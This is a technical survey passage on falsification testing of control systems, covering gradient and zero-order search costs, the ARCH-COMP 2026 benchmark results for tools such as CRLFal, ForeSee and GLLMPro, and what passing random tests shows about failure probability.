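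| Language model | Simulations | Total time | With simulations ten minutes longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 15.5 | 1.1 minutes | 156 minutes |
| gpt-5-nano | 9.3 | 1.7 minutes | 95 minutes |
| gpt-5-mini | 4.7 | 6.4 minutes | 53 minutes |

The model that needed the fewest simulations took the longest on this fast simulator, but it would finish first on a slow one. Random sampling needed about 251 simulations for the same requirement. If each simulation took less than about 1.5 seconds, random sampling would on average finish before gpt-5-mini, and it would incur no fees. The researchers put the fees for their whole evaluation at about $100.

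They did not compare running times with those of other tools. Competition entrants use different computers and different versions of Matlab, and only some methods run on graphics processors.

### What a gradient costs

Forward differences are the simplest way to estimate a gradient from scores alone, with *d* + 1 simulations. The estimated slope for input number *i* is

(*f*(*x* + *he*ᵢ) − *f*(*x*)) / *h*,

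where *h* is a small step and *e*ᵢ is a list with 1 in position *i* and 0 elsewhere. A gradient therefore takes 11 simulations for AT1 and 127 for the wind turbine.

The step size needs care because simulators make small numerical errors. Suppose each score is off by at most δ, and the slope changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. The error in the estimated slope is then at most *Lh*/2 + 2δ/*h*, where *h* is the step size. For *L* = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the best step is 0.02, which limits the error to 0.02. A step of 0.0001 could give an error of 2, which is enough to reverse the sign of most slopes.

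Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, that a simulation's accuracy is often adjustable, but higher accuracy takes more computing time. The quantity to minimise is then the number of simulations multiplied by the time each takes at the chosen accuracy. Coarse simulations can increase the total computing time if the search has to estimate slopes from them.

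#### The adjoint method

If the simulator's code is available, a program can compute the whole gradient by working backwards through a single run. Suppose a car's speed changes at each step by the rule *v* ← *v* + *u* − 0.1*v*², where *u* is the throttle and the last term is air resistance. The car starts at rest, and the throttle is 2 at each of three steps. The forward run gives speeds of 2, 3.6 and 4.304.

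The backward pass asks how much the final speed depends on each earlier value:

1. The last throttle value adds directly to the final speed, so its effect is 1.
2. The speed before the last step has an effect of 1 − 0.2 × 3.6 = 0.28. The second throttle value adds directly to that speed, so its effect is also 0.28.
3. The speed one step earlier has an effect of 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6 on the next speed, and so 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.168 on the final one. That is the effect of the first throttle value.

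If the score is a speed limit minus the final speed, its gradient is (−0.168, −0.28, −1). Forward differences would have needed four simulations to estimate this gradient, and would need 501 with 500 steps. The adjoint method would still need only one forward run and one backward pass.

Gasnikov and colleagues state that if a program computes the score in *T* elementary operations, another program can compute the score and its full gradient in at most *CT* operations, where *C* does not depend on the number of inputs. The backward pass needs the intermediate values of the forward run, so a long simulation can use a lot of memory. Storing only some of these values and recomputing the rest saves memory.

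If *C* is 4, an adjoint gradient of a one-minute simulation takes four minutes, so 25 hours of computing is enough for 375 gradients, whatever the number of inputs. In the same time, forward differences produce 136 gradients on AT1 and 11 on the wind turbine. All the simulations for one finite-difference gradient can run in parallel, which narrows the gap in waiting time but does not reduce the total computing.

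The adjoint method does not work on a closed simulation package or a physical test rig, because it needs the sequence of operations that produced the score.

### The price of missing gradients on a convex score

A zero-order method does not have to estimate every slope before it moves. It can draw a random direction *u* from a standard normal distribution and use two simulations to compute

*g* = ((*f*(*x* + μ*u*) − *f*(*x*)) / μ) *u*.

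Averaged over all directions, *g* equals the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of the score, but a single draw is very noisy. If the score is linear with a slope of 1 in one input and 0 in the rest, the average squared length of *g* is *d* + 2, while that of the true gradient is 1. The search has to take shorter steps to control this noise, so it needs more of them, which cancels the saving on each step.

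Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny worked out the total cost for convex functions. A convex function never curves downwards, so any local minimum is also global. Suppose its slope changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, the search starts within a distance *R* of a minimum, and it must come within ε of the lowest score. Up to constant factors, Gasnikov and colleagues give these costs:

| Method | With gradients | With scores only |
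|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descent | *LR*²/ε gradients | *d* × *LR*²/ε simulations |
| Accelerated descent | √(*LR*²/ε) gradients | *d* × √(*LR*²/ε) simulations |

If *LR*²/ε is 10,000, accelerated descent needs on the order of 100 gradients. Without gradients, it needs on the order of 1,000 simulations for 10 inputs and 12,600 for 126 inputs. Robustness scores have kinks, so the bound for convex functions with kinks may be more relevant. Nesterov and Spokoiny's version of that bound grows with *d*², and Ohad Shamir later reduced the growth to linear in *d*.

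John Duchi and colleagues, in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013), proved a lower bound for a different problem, in which each score includes chance. In a tester's terms, the simulator draws a new random seed each round, and the search may run one or two inputs with it. The average score over all seeds is convex, and its slopes have a fixed limit. The number of rounds needed to come within ε of the minimum is then proportional to:

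- *d*/ε² with two inputs per seed
- *d*²/ε² with one input per seed.

Gradient methods need about 1/ε² rounds, so searching without gradients again takes about *d* times as many. With *d* = 10 and ε = 0.1, testing two inputs per round with the same seed, instead of one input, reduces the rounds needed from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants. A tester comparing two inputs on a random simulator should therefore run both with the same seed, so that most of the chance variation cancels out.

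The lower bound of Duchi and colleagues does not apply to a simulator that always returns the same exact score. Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems*, proved one that does. On smooth convex functions, any method that succeeds at least two-thirds of the time needs a number of simulations proportional to

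*d* × min(*d*, √(*LR*²/ε)).

At moderate accuracy this bound matches the accelerated method in the table, so no zero-order method can remove the factor *d*. At high accuracy the bound stops growing at *d*². For quadratic functions, this is because a quadratic in *d* inputs has (*d* + 1)(*d* + 2)/2 coefficients, so that many simulations determine it completely (66 for ten inputs, 8,128 for 126). Finding the minimum then takes no further simulations.

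These bounds describe how the number of simulations grows, but they are of little use for deciding how many to run. For ten inputs and *LR*²/ε = 10,000, the constants that Dorn and colleagues prove give a lower bound of only four simulations.

The factor *d* can also be too pessimistic, because it describes the worst function in the class. Gasnikov and colleagues mention a method that uses scores alone to fine-tune language models with around a billion adjustable numbers. The worst-case bound implies that this would be hopeless. One possible explanation, which they call a hypothesis, is that far fewer directions really affect the score. The same may hold in falsification. In AT1, for instance, the last two throttle values have no effect.

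### The price of a guarantee on any other score

Robustness scores are rarely convex, so these results apply at most to the final descent to a single local minimum. A guarantee for the whole search space requires far more simulations. In the worst-case theorem Chewi states, the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs, for geometric reasons.

Scale every input to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the score changes by at most *L* times the largest change in any input, and every test so far has returned the same positive score, *c*. Divide each input's range into *m* equal parts, which cuts the search space into *m*^*d* small cubes. With fewer than *m*^*d* tests, at least one cube has no test inside it. The score could equal *c* everywhere outside that cube and fall towards its centre at the steepest permitted slope, reaching

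*c* − *L*/(2*m*).

This is negative whenever *m* is less than *L*/(2*c*), so the untested cube could contain a counterexample that fits all the results.

If *L* is 11 times *c*, the argument works for *m* = 5, and ruling out a counterexample takes at least 5^*d* tests. That is 25 tests for two inputs and 9.8 million for ten, which would take almost 19 years at one minute per simulation. For the wind turbine's 126 inputs, the minimum is about 10^88. A grid with six values per input would be enough, because every combination of inputs would then be so close to a tested one that its score could not be negative.

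Gradients do not help here because the score is flat outside the hidden cube, so every gradient there is zero. Smoothing the edges of the dip so that the gradient exists everywhere changes only the constants. Randomising the search does not help much either. If the dip is in a cube chosen at random, 1,500 tests of a system with ten inputs have at most a 0.015% chance of hitting it.

How much gradients help therefore depends on what the search is doing. On a convex score, they can cut the number of runs by a factor of about *d*, though computing each gradient takes as much work as a few extra runs. When the hard part is finding the region around the right minimum, gradients may save nothing.

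### Falsification with gradients

Falsification methods that use gradients therefore usually combine descent with a global search.

#### Grey-box descent on a steam condenser

Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, tested neural-network controllers in Simulink. Their method does not need the model's equations, but it does need linearisations, which are local straight-line approximations of how the system responds. Simulink can supply these. The descent works as follows:

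1. Simulate the current input. Find the critical time *t*\* and the nearest point *z*\* at which the state would reach the limit.
2. Linearise the model at several times along the run. This gives matrices *A*(*t*) and *B*(*t*), which describe how small changes in the state and the input affect the state's rate of change.
3. Set λ(*t*\*) = *x*(*t*\*) − *z*\*, where *x* is the state, and solve dλ/d*t* = −*A*(*t*)ᵀλ backwards to time zero.
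4. Change the input at every moment by −*hB*(*t*)ᵀλ(*t*), cut off any values outside the permitted range, and simulate again.

Step 3 is the adjoint method in continuous time. The step size *h* grows after an improvement and shrinks after a failure. Aiming at the fixed point *z*\* avoids differentiating the minimum and maximum in the robustness rules. The method adjusts the whole input signal rather than just a few control points.

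The main experiment used a steam condenser with the same pressure requirement as the competition benchmark. Its controller was a recurrent neural network, which has internal memory, and the search could vary the steam flow between 3.99 and 4.01. The researchers ran uniform random sampling and simulated annealing 50 times each, with and without descent, and stopped each run after 60 seconds. In the runs with descent, the search switched from random sampling to descent after 50 consecutive samples without improvement, and from annealing to descent after 30.

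| Search | Runs that found a counterexample | Average simulations | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 50 | 600 | over 60 seconds |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 | over 60 seconds |
| Random sampling with descent | 50 of 50 | 87 | 15.8 seconds |
| Simulated annealing with descent | 50 of 50 | 62 | 13.1 seconds |

The total time works out to about 0.1 seconds per simulation without descent and 0.2 seconds with it. Linearising and working backwards therefore roughly doubled the time per simulation, which is a small slowdown given that every run with descent succeeded.

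Descent alone reduced the robustness on this system from around 0.2 to about 0.0003 from each of three constant inputs, but never made it negative. This may be partly because the method minimises the distance to the limit, which is smallest when the pressure just touches it, so crossing the limit would not reduce the distance further. The combined searches found counterexamples, but these were also narrow, with an average robustness of about −0.002. On a simpler system, descent alone produced a violation of less than a millionth. A tester would need to repeat such a run with stricter simulator settings to check that the violation is not a numerical error.

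The comparison may also overstate the gradient's benefit, since part of the improvement could come from adjusting the whole signal. The linearisation requires smooth networks, so the published method does not cover the common ReLU networks, which are not smooth. The method could run on a black box by estimating the linearisations numerically, but Yaghoubi and Fainekos strongly recommend computing them analytically because that is faster and more accurate.

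#### Joining pieces of a run

Systems that switch between modes are harder, because a small change in the input can send the run through a different sequence of modes. Kuřátko and Ratschan (2014), in *Combined Global and Local Search for the Falsification of Hybrid Systems*, search for a run from a permitted starting state to an unsafe state by assembling it from short simulated pieces. The pieces need not fit together at first. The cost of a chain of pieces adds up three things:

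- the distance from the permitted starting states to the beginning of the first piece
- the gaps between one piece and the next
- the distance from the end of the last piece to the unsafe states.

A shortest-path algorithm picks the chain with the lowest total weight, and gradient descent then moves the pieces to close the gaps. If gaps remain when descent stops, the search adds random states, simulates forwards and backwards from them, and looks for a chain with a lower total weight. Because each piece is short, a change at its start affects its end less than it would in a complete run. The method also does not need a fixed limit on run length.

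The researchers tested this on a standard navigation problem with 16 modes. They compared it with a method that simulated complete runs from random starting states and applied gradient descent to the promising ones. They ran each method 100 times with different random seeds.

| Method | Successful attempts | Average simulated time per success |
|---|---|---|
| Joined pieces | 99 | 1,937 |
| Complete runs of length 10 | 85 | 1,260 |
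| Complete runs of length 20 | 89 | 2,935 |

The last column gives simulated time, which is a fairer measure than the number of simulations because the pieces are much shorter than the complete runs. Joining pieces was the most reliable method, but complete runs needed less simulated time when the tester happened to choose a good length. All three methods used gradients, so the experiment does not show how much the gradients contributed.

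Kuřátko and Ratschan also prove that their search finds a failing run with probability 1, provided that one exists and that descent succeeds from any chain close enough to it. As with random sampling, the proof gives no useful limit on how long the search takes. The method needs a simulator that can start from any state, which many black-box simulators cannot do. In practice it accepts a chain whose gaps are very small but not zero, so a tester should replay the result as one continuous run.

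#### Differentiating the program

Automatic differentiation computes derivatives by applying the rules of calculus to each operation in a program. Bennani (2020), in *Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Automatic Differentiation*, describes work in progress on applying this to Zélus, a programming language for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches. Each variable's value is stored with its derivatives. For *z* = *x* + *x* sin *y*, with *x* = 5 and *y* = 3, the program computes the value 5.71 and the derivatives 1.14 and −4.95 in the same pass.

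This forward version carries one derivative for each input, so the computation it needs grows with *d*, as with finite differences. However, it needs no step size, so it avoids the error a bad one would cause.

Branches in the program can make the derivative wrong even when the value is right. Bennani gives the example of a program that returns 25 if *x* is exactly 5 and *x*² otherwise. It squares every number correctly, but the derivative at 5 comes out as 0 instead of 10 because that branch returns a constant. An error at one isolated input rarely matters to a search, but a branch where the result jumps is more serious.

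### When gradients mislead

In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022), Hyung Ju Suh and colleagues examined when a simulator's gradients are worth using to train controllers. Training uses the same derivatives as falsification but seeks good behaviour instead of failures. According to *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026), they found that whether the gradients are worth using depends on how smooth the score is and how large the derivatives of each simulation step are.

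*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) describes two ways to estimate the gradient of an average score over many randomly varied inputs. A first-order estimate averages the gradients that the simulator returns for each sample, while a zero-order estimate uses only the samples' scores.

#### Jumps

Averaging gradients leaves out the effect of a jump in the score, and the result can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the score is 0.1*x* below *x* = 5 and 0.1*x* − 1 from 5 upwards, as might happen if a gearbox shifts at that point. The slope is 0.1 on both sides, so a search that uses gradients to lower the score will reduce *x*. But increasing *x* from just below 5 to just above it lowers the score by almost 1. If the samples are spread evenly over a range of length 1 that includes the jump, the slope of their average score is −0.9, so the search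 should increase *x*. A zero-order method estimates this slope correctly, apart from sampling noise.

Switching systems have a related problem. Kuřátko and Ratschan note that the derivative can break down when a run only just touches the boundary at which the system changes mode. A slightly different input either misses the boundary or crosses it, and the two runs may develop quite differently. They also list difficulties such as systems that switch infinitely often in a finite time and descents that leave the permitted states. In all these cases their method abandons the descent and returns to global search.

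#### Chaos and stiff contact

The derivative of a long run is a product of the derivatives of its steps. If each step magnifies a small difference by 10%, 100 steps magnify it almost 14,000 times. Chaotic systems typically magnify differences in this way, so a gradient can be exact but useless.

The rule *x* ← 4*x*(1 − *x*), a textbook example of chaos, keeps *x* between 0 and 1. After 20 steps, the result rises and falls 524,288 times as the starting value goes from 0 to 1. Near the middle of that range, the slope is typically about 700,000 in size, but it describes the result over less than a millionth of the range. Moving the starting value any further gives an effectively random result.

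Averaging the gradients hardly helps, because they are large and point both ways. A zero-order estimate multiplies the score at *x* + σ*w* by *w*/σ, where *w* is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. For σ = 0.1, the standard deviation of this estimate is at most 10, since the score never exceeds 1. The first-order estimate would need about five billion times as many samples to be as precise. The average score in this example is nearly flat, so even a perfect estimate would be of little use, but the zero-order estimate would show the flatness after far fewer simulations.

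Stiff contact has a similar effect. When a simulated foot meets a hard floor, a tiny change in height causes a large change in force, so the derivative of that step is very large. This matters less when the contact itself is the failure. If a car must never touch a pedestrian, the search can stop at the first contact, and only the derivatives before it are relevant. But a walking robot or a gripper makes contact from the beginning, so its gradients pass through many contacts before any failure.

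Simulators that return gradients are becoming easier to find, and *Backpropagating Through Simulation* lists Brax, MuJoCo's MJX version and NVIDIA's Newton among them. A tester can check a gradient with one extra simulation, by taking a step as long as the search will use and comparing the actual change in score with the predicted change. In the gearbox example, the gradient predicts that a step from 4.8 to 5.2 will raise the score by 0.04, but the step lowers it by 0.96.

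## What the 2026 benchmark competition found

The Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems competition (ARCH-COMP) is the closest thing falsification research has to a shared test. Its falsification category has run every year since 2017. The participants agree on a set of models and requirements, run their tools on their own machines, and submit their results with the inputs they found. Khandait and colleagues list eight entrants for 2026: ARIsTEO, ATheNA, CRLFal, FalCAuN, FlexiFal, ForeSee, GLLMPro and Ψ-TaLiRo. FalCAuN learns a finite-state model of the system from its runs. Ψ-TaLiRo is the Python version of S-TaLiRo, and its main entry was ConBO-LS.

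Most of the methods involve chance, so each tool runs ten times on each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per run. The report also gives results for uniform random sampling under the same rules.

### Models and input formats

The benchmark has 30 requirements on 12 models:

| Model | Requirements | Input in the fixed format |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission (AT) | 10 | throttle and brake, with jumps at most every 5 seconds |
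| Engine fuel control (AFC) | 3 | throttle in ten segments, constant engine speed |
| Magnet held up by a neural network (NN) | 3 | reference height in three segments |
| Chain of five cars (CC) | 6 | throttle and brake of one car, 20 segments each |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance (F16) | 1 | three starting angles |
| Steam condenser with a neural-network controller (SC) | 1 | steam flow in 20 segments |
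| Pacemaker (PM) | 1 | lower limit on the heart rate, in five segments |
| Five synthetic models (SB) | 5 | one or two signals, with jumps at most every 6 seconds |

In the free format, participants choose how to build the signals. They agreed to make reasonable choices that were not based on knowledge of the solutions, and to settle any disputes by common sense. The fuel-control and synthetic models appear only in the fixed format.

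The format can greatly change how hard a requirement is to falsify. In the free format, random sampling falsified AT51, which concerns holding first gear, in only one of ten runs, after 923 simulations. In the fixed format it succeeded in every run, after 20.5 simulations on average. Sudden jumps in the throttle presumably make the gearbox leave first gear too soon. AT52, the same requirement for second gear, was harder in the fixed format, where it took 74.1 simulations on average instead of 4.1.

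### Reading the scores

The falsification rate is the number of runs out of ten that found a counterexample. The report also gives the mean number of simulations, which is meant to include only successful runs.

Leaving out the failed runs flatters a tool that often fails. CCx, for example, requires all four gaps in the chain of cars to stay above 7.5 for 50 seconds. In the fixed format, ATheNA falsified it in three runs, with a mean of 46.7 simulations, while ConBO-LS falsified it in all ten, with a mean of 244.2. ATheNA looks five times as fast. But if its seven failed runs used their full 1,500 simulations, it needed about 3,550 simulations per counterexample. For a tool that succeeds in a share *p* of its runs, with a mean of *S* over those runs and a budget of *B*, the cost per counterexample is

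*S* + *B*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

Ten runs are also a small sample. A tool that succeeds 74% of the time in the long run has a 5% chance of succeeding in all ten runs. With random sampling, the number of simulations before a success has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so an average over ten runs can easily be off by a third. A difference such as 9.7 against 7.6 simulations is therefore too small to show which method is better.

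### Results on the harder requirements

Each cell below gives the number of successful runs out of ten, with the mean number of simulations in brackets. A dash means the tool has no result of its own in that format.

| Tool | AT1, free | AT1, fixed | AT6b, free | AT6b, fixed | CC4, free | CC4, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 | 0 | 10 (251.3) | 10 (472.2) | 0 | 0 |
| ARIsTEO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 (981.8) | 0 | 0 |
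| ATheNA | 0 | 0 | 8 (280.0) | 9 (293.6) | 2 (618.0) | 1 (557.0) |
| CRLFal | – | 10 (30.7) | – | 10 (53.3) | – | 8 (43.6) |
| FalCAuN | 10 (448.0) | – | 0 | – | 10 (474.0), unconfirmed | – |
| FlexiFal | – | – | – | 10 (265.0) | – | – |
| ForeSee | 8 (472.6) | 8 (472.6) | 10 (252.4) | 10 (252.4) | 8 (522.8) | 8 (522.8) |
| GLLMPro | – | 10 (1.0) | – | 9 (316.7) | – | – |
| ConBO-LS | 0 | 5 (1,131.7) | 9 (544.6) | 6 (782.2) | 0 | 1 |

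On AT1, a speed limit of 120 miles per hour, random sampling found no counterexample in either format. GLLMPro, which asks a language model for inputs, found one on its first simulation in every run, while CRLFal needed 30.7 simulations on average. One of FalCAuN's three throttle values is full throttle, which probably helps it on this requirement. ATheNA's engineers gave it a function that rewards high throttle and low brake, but its simulated annealing never found a counterexample.

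On AT6b, the requirement on engine and road speed, no tool with its own free-format results did better than random sampling, and ARIsTEO failed in every run. The limits of ARIsTEO's simple surrogate cannot fully explain this, because ARIsTEO falsified AT6b in five of ten runs the year before with the same stated settings (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*). On the similar AT6c, it went from ten successes to none, a change far too large to attribute to chance. Neither report explains the decline.

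CC4 requires that, at every moment in the first 65 seconds, a five-second stretch with a gap of at least 8 between the last two cars begins within the next 30 seconds. It is hard to violate because an input has to keep the gap below 8, or bring it back below 8 every few seconds, for about half a minute. Random sampling and ARIsTEO never found such an input.

ConBO-LS falsified CC4 once in the fixed format, so its mean and median simulation counts should be equal, but the report gives 1,387.3 and 1,500. These figures make sense if the nine failed runs were counted as 1,500 simulations each and the successful run took 373. Other ConBO-LS means may also include failed runs.

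No tool falsified the steam condenser in the 2026 competition. ARIsTEO, ATheNA, ForeSee and ConBO-LS failed in both formats, and FalCAuN failed in the free format. Counterexamples do exist, because Yaghoubi and Fainekos had already found them by combining random and gradient searches on a condenser with the same pressure requirement.

### How much better than random sampling?

The report gives random-sampling results for 18 of the 22 requirements in the free format. Random sampling falsified 12 of them in every run, four in some runs, and two (AT1 and CC4) in none. In the fixed format, the report gives results for 22 requirements. Random sampling falsified 15 of these in every run, three in some runs, and four in none.

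These figures correct a misleading table in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, which shows random sampling failing on six requirements in the free format. According to the 2025 report by Khandait and colleagues, nobody tested random sampling on four of them: the condenser, the F-16 and two of the magnet requirements. In the fixed format, random sampling falsified one of those two magnet requirements, NNx, in eight of ten runs.

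Kundu and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty by the percentage of random runs that violate the requirement. In the fixed-format benchmark, this ranges from around 67% for AT53 to around 0.2% for AT6b, and random sampling never falsified some requirements. On easy problems, a tool has little room to improve on random sampling, and its setup can make it slower. FlexiFal took 75 simulations on AT53, while random sampling took 1.5, presumably because FlexiFal collects a batch of data before fitting its decision tree.

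CRLFal, which learns from the system's outputs during a run, improved on random sampling most consistently. It succeeded in every run on 15 of the 16 transmission and car-chain requirements, averaging between 4.2 and 53.3 simulations depending on the requirement. On the remaining one, CC4, it succeeded in eight runs. On AT6b it needed about a ninth as many simulations as random sampling.

GLLMPro's results were less consistent. It falsified the pacemaker in every run, after 4.8 simulations on average, while random sampling succeeded in six runs and averaged 575.8 simulations. On CC5, a requirement on the gaps between cars, GLLMPro succeeded in only seven runs and averaged 250.9 simulations, while random sampling succeeded in all ten and averaged 37.4. LLM-Falsifier also had trouble with CC5 when its prompt included the signal names, so what a language model has learned about cars may be unhelpful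 for this requirement.

The tools that rely on scores alone had mixed results. ConBO-LS did better than random sampling on four of the 18 free-format requirements and worse on 12, though many of the differences could be due to chance. The gap was large on the magnet requirement NN, where ConBO-LS needed a mean of 366.9 simulations to find a counterexample and random sampling needed 38.6. ConBO-LS starts with 100 sampled inputs, which would contain a counterexample in more than nine runs out of ten if they came from the same search space as the random-sampling entry. The two entries may therefore have used different input signals.

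The clearest evidence for ConBO-LS comes from AFC27, a requirement that limits how far the air-fuel ratio may stray after the throttle jumps. ConBO-LS falsified it in every run, with a median of 101 simulations, while random sampling never did. ConBO-LS starts using its surrogate to select inputs after the first 100 simulations, so in a typical run the first input it selected this way was a counterexample.

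ForeSee's results varied widely between requirements. It falsified AFC27 in every run, after 2.5 simulations on average, and succeeded in eight runs each on AT1 and CC4. But it never falsified CC2, which random sampling falsified in every run after about 12 simulations in the fixed format. CC2 contains a single comparison, a minimum gap of 15 between the last two cars, so ForeSee amounts to CMA-ES on this requirement. If each of its ten searches had started with ten inputs spread evenly over the same space, the chance of all 100 missing would have been less than 1 in 4,000. ForeSee must therefore have started from a much narrower distribution or used different signals.

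### What the validation checks

The organisers have used an independent checker since 2021. Participants submit each input they found, and Tanmay Khandait, who led the validation in 2026, replayed the inputs on a reference setup. The checker tests three things:

- whether the input stays within the permitted ranges
- whether it really violates the requirement
- whether the reported robustness agrees with that verdict.

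The organisers found no sign of cheating, and the discrepancies had more ordinary causes. For example, one fuel-control rule requires the throttle to stay below 61.2 degrees, and some valid inputs rounded to exactly 61.2 when participants exported them to a file. Part-X, a second Ψ-TaLiRo method with its own table, reported ten successes on each of two fuel-control requirements, but the checker confirmed none of them. FalCAuN evaluates signals only at separate moments, so it can miss what happens in between. This is why the checker did not confirm its results on CC4.

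Some results remain unchecked because the checker does not support the F-16 or the synthetic models. In the 2025 round, it also rejected several magnet results from ARIsTEO and ATheNA that people found to be correct when they inspected them by hand. The participant who had written the checker was no longer taking part, and nobody had time to find the bug.

Checking that a counterexample is valid does not confirm how many simulations the tool used to find it. Other ARCH-COMP categories have an automated system that runs each tool on the same hardware and archives the code. According to Holzinger and Ladner's *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (2026), no falsification tool was evaluated this way in 2026, so the simulation counts are the participants' own.

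### Limits on comparing the tools

The results tables look like league tables, but the entries in a row often come from different experiments:

- CRLFal and FlexiFal ran only in the fixed format, and the free-format table repeats their results. ForeSee's results on the transmission and the car chain are also identical in both formats.
- CRLFal had 100 simulations per run instead of 1,500. A larger budget might have raised its success rate on CC4.
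- ConBO-LS shared one budget of 1,500 simulations among all of a model's requirements.
- The Ψ-TaLiRo results date from 2025, since its team submitted no new ones.
- ATheNA's developers wrote a scoring function for each requirement after reverse-engineering the model. For AT51, the function pulls the first three throttle points towards 35%, 0% and 50%, which is close to telling the search where to look.
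- FalCAuN's mean and median on AT1 are both exactly 448, as they were in 2025. If its search is deterministic, ten successes carry little more information than one.

A tester could also score one set of random inputs against all ten transmission requirements without changing the mean for each requirement, so the shared budget is a weaker excuse for ConBO-LS's results than it may seem.

The tables also omit running time. Only Part-X's entry gives a breakdown, in which simulation took between 39% and 96% of the total time, depending on the requirement. Simulation counts alone can therefore leave out more than half the running time. Timing the tools on one machine would help, but it could still miss training done beforehand. Kundu and colleagues timed FlexiFal in their own study with a one-hour limit, but they had trained its neural-network surrogates in advance on other hardware.

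Holzinger and Ladner also point out that participants usually know every benchmark beforehand and can tune their tools to it. Someone who uses the same tool on a new system would probably keep the default settings. The organisers tried secret benchmarks in 2026, but only in the category for systems with piecewise affine equations.

Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner for 2026. They found that no tool had a definitive advantage over all the others, and they advise engineers to choose according to their own needs.

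### What changed from 2025

CRLFal and GLLMPro joined in 2026, but FReaK, the tool with the linear surrogate, did not return. FReaK was the strongest entrant in the free format in 2025. In every run, it falsified all 21 requirements for which it had results in that format.

| Requirement and format | FReaK, 2025 | Best confirmed result, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AT1, free | 10 (4.8) | ForeSee, 8 (472.6) |
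| AT1, fixed | 10 (4.5) | GLLMPro, 10 (1.0) |
| AT6b, free | 10 (6.2) | random sampling, 10 (251.3) |
| AT6b, fixed | 10 (17.4) | CRLFal, 10 (53.3) |
| CC4, free | 10 (176.7) | ForeSee, 8 (522.8) |
| CC4, fixed | 10 (1,349.9) | CRLFal, 8 (43.6) |
| SC, free | 10 (45.1) | none |

This table omits FalCAuN's results on AT1 and CC4, for which the 2026 report gives no validated figure. The free-format results were weaker in 2026 because the best tool did not take part, not because falsification methods got worse. A requirement that no entrant falsifies in a given year, such as the condenser requirement, may therefore be easy for a tool that did not enter.

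FReaK's fixed-format result on CC4 calls for some caution, because at least one run must have exceeded the limit of 1,500 simulations. With a median of 1,201, the mean could not otherwise have reached 1,349.9. FReaK's mean on CCx was 1,723.6, and FlexiFal's on one synthetic model was 7,000, so not all the 2025 participants kept to the limit.

### How far the benchmark represents modern systems

The benchmark covers some of what makes autonomous systems hard to test, including feedback, switches between modes and requirements with deadlines. Neural networks control the magnet and the condenser, and the five synthetic models are trained networks. No tool falsified SB2, one of the synthetic models, in 2025 or 2026.

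The competition does not cover environments as rich as those of a self-driving car or a delivery robot. None of its models processes camera images or has to recognise a pedestrian. In the fixed format, the search sets the values of 3 to 40 numbers, and runs last at most about 100 simulated seconds. The transmission model alone accounts for a third of the requirements, so a method that suits gearboxes and throttles has an advantage.

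The models are also quick enough to run thousands of times. A tool that needs 500 simulations does well on CC4 but could be useless on the slow models that ARIsTEO targets.

Older evidence suggests that success on standard benchmarks may not carry over to learned controllers. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) compared four falsification methods on systems with AI controllers, including several for adaptive cruise control, and ran each method 30 times. Each method failed on at least one system that another had falsified. The study predates CRLFal, FReaK and the language-model tools, so it does not show how they would perform. A tester with a new learned controller has good reason to try several methods, including random sampling.

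## What a search that finds nothing shows

When a search for failures exhausts its budget without finding any, either the system has none or the search missed them, as happened with the steam condenser in the 2026 competition. The result alone does not show which is true.

Three questions are easy to confuse at this point:

- whether any permitted input makes the system fail in the simulator
- how likely a failure is in normal use
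- whether the real system would behave as the simulator does.

Random tests can put a limit on the probability of a failure, but they cannot rule failures out.

### Passing random tests

Suppose a tester draws *N* inputs independently from some distribution, and each draw has a probability *p* of violating the requirement. All *N* tests then pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* were large, a clean record would be very unlikely. Setting its probability to 5% gives the largest *p* that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

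(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ 3/*N*.

The 3 is a rounded value of −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.

| Random tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure probability | Time at one minute per test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1.7 hours |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 25 hours |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 10 days |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 5.7 years |

The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is. If the true failure probability were above 0.2%, the system would pass all 1,500 tests less than 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that the system is safe, and the bound stays above zero however many tests it passes.

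The bound also holds only for the distribution that supplied the tests. The estimate that fewer than about one input in 5,000 violates AT1, the speed limit of 120 miles per hour, applies only to inputs drawn uniformly. A driver joining a motorway may well hold the throttle down for many seconds, but uniform draws at each control point almost never produce such an input. The violation could be far more common on the road than in the tests.

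### Why the formula fails for guided searches

The formula assumes that every test has the same chance of failing, whatever the earlier results were. A guided search violates this assumption because it uses earlier results to look for tests that are more likely to fail.

In the two-well example, 2% of inputs are counterexamples, but nine out of ten random starts lead gradient descent into the wide well, which contains no counterexamples. Twenty such descents take about 900 simulations. Entering *N* = 900 in the formula gives a bound of 0.33%, a sixth of the true share.

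Only the 20 random starts are independent. With *N* = 20, the formula gives a bound of 14% on the probability that a random start leads to a counterexample, and the true value is 10%. The same 14% bound applies to the size of the falsifying set, because any start inside the set is already a counterexample. This bound is valid but about 40 times weaker than the invalid one.

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, attribute the difficulty to the way guided searches concentrate their tests, which finds failures quickly but leaves other regions thinly tested.

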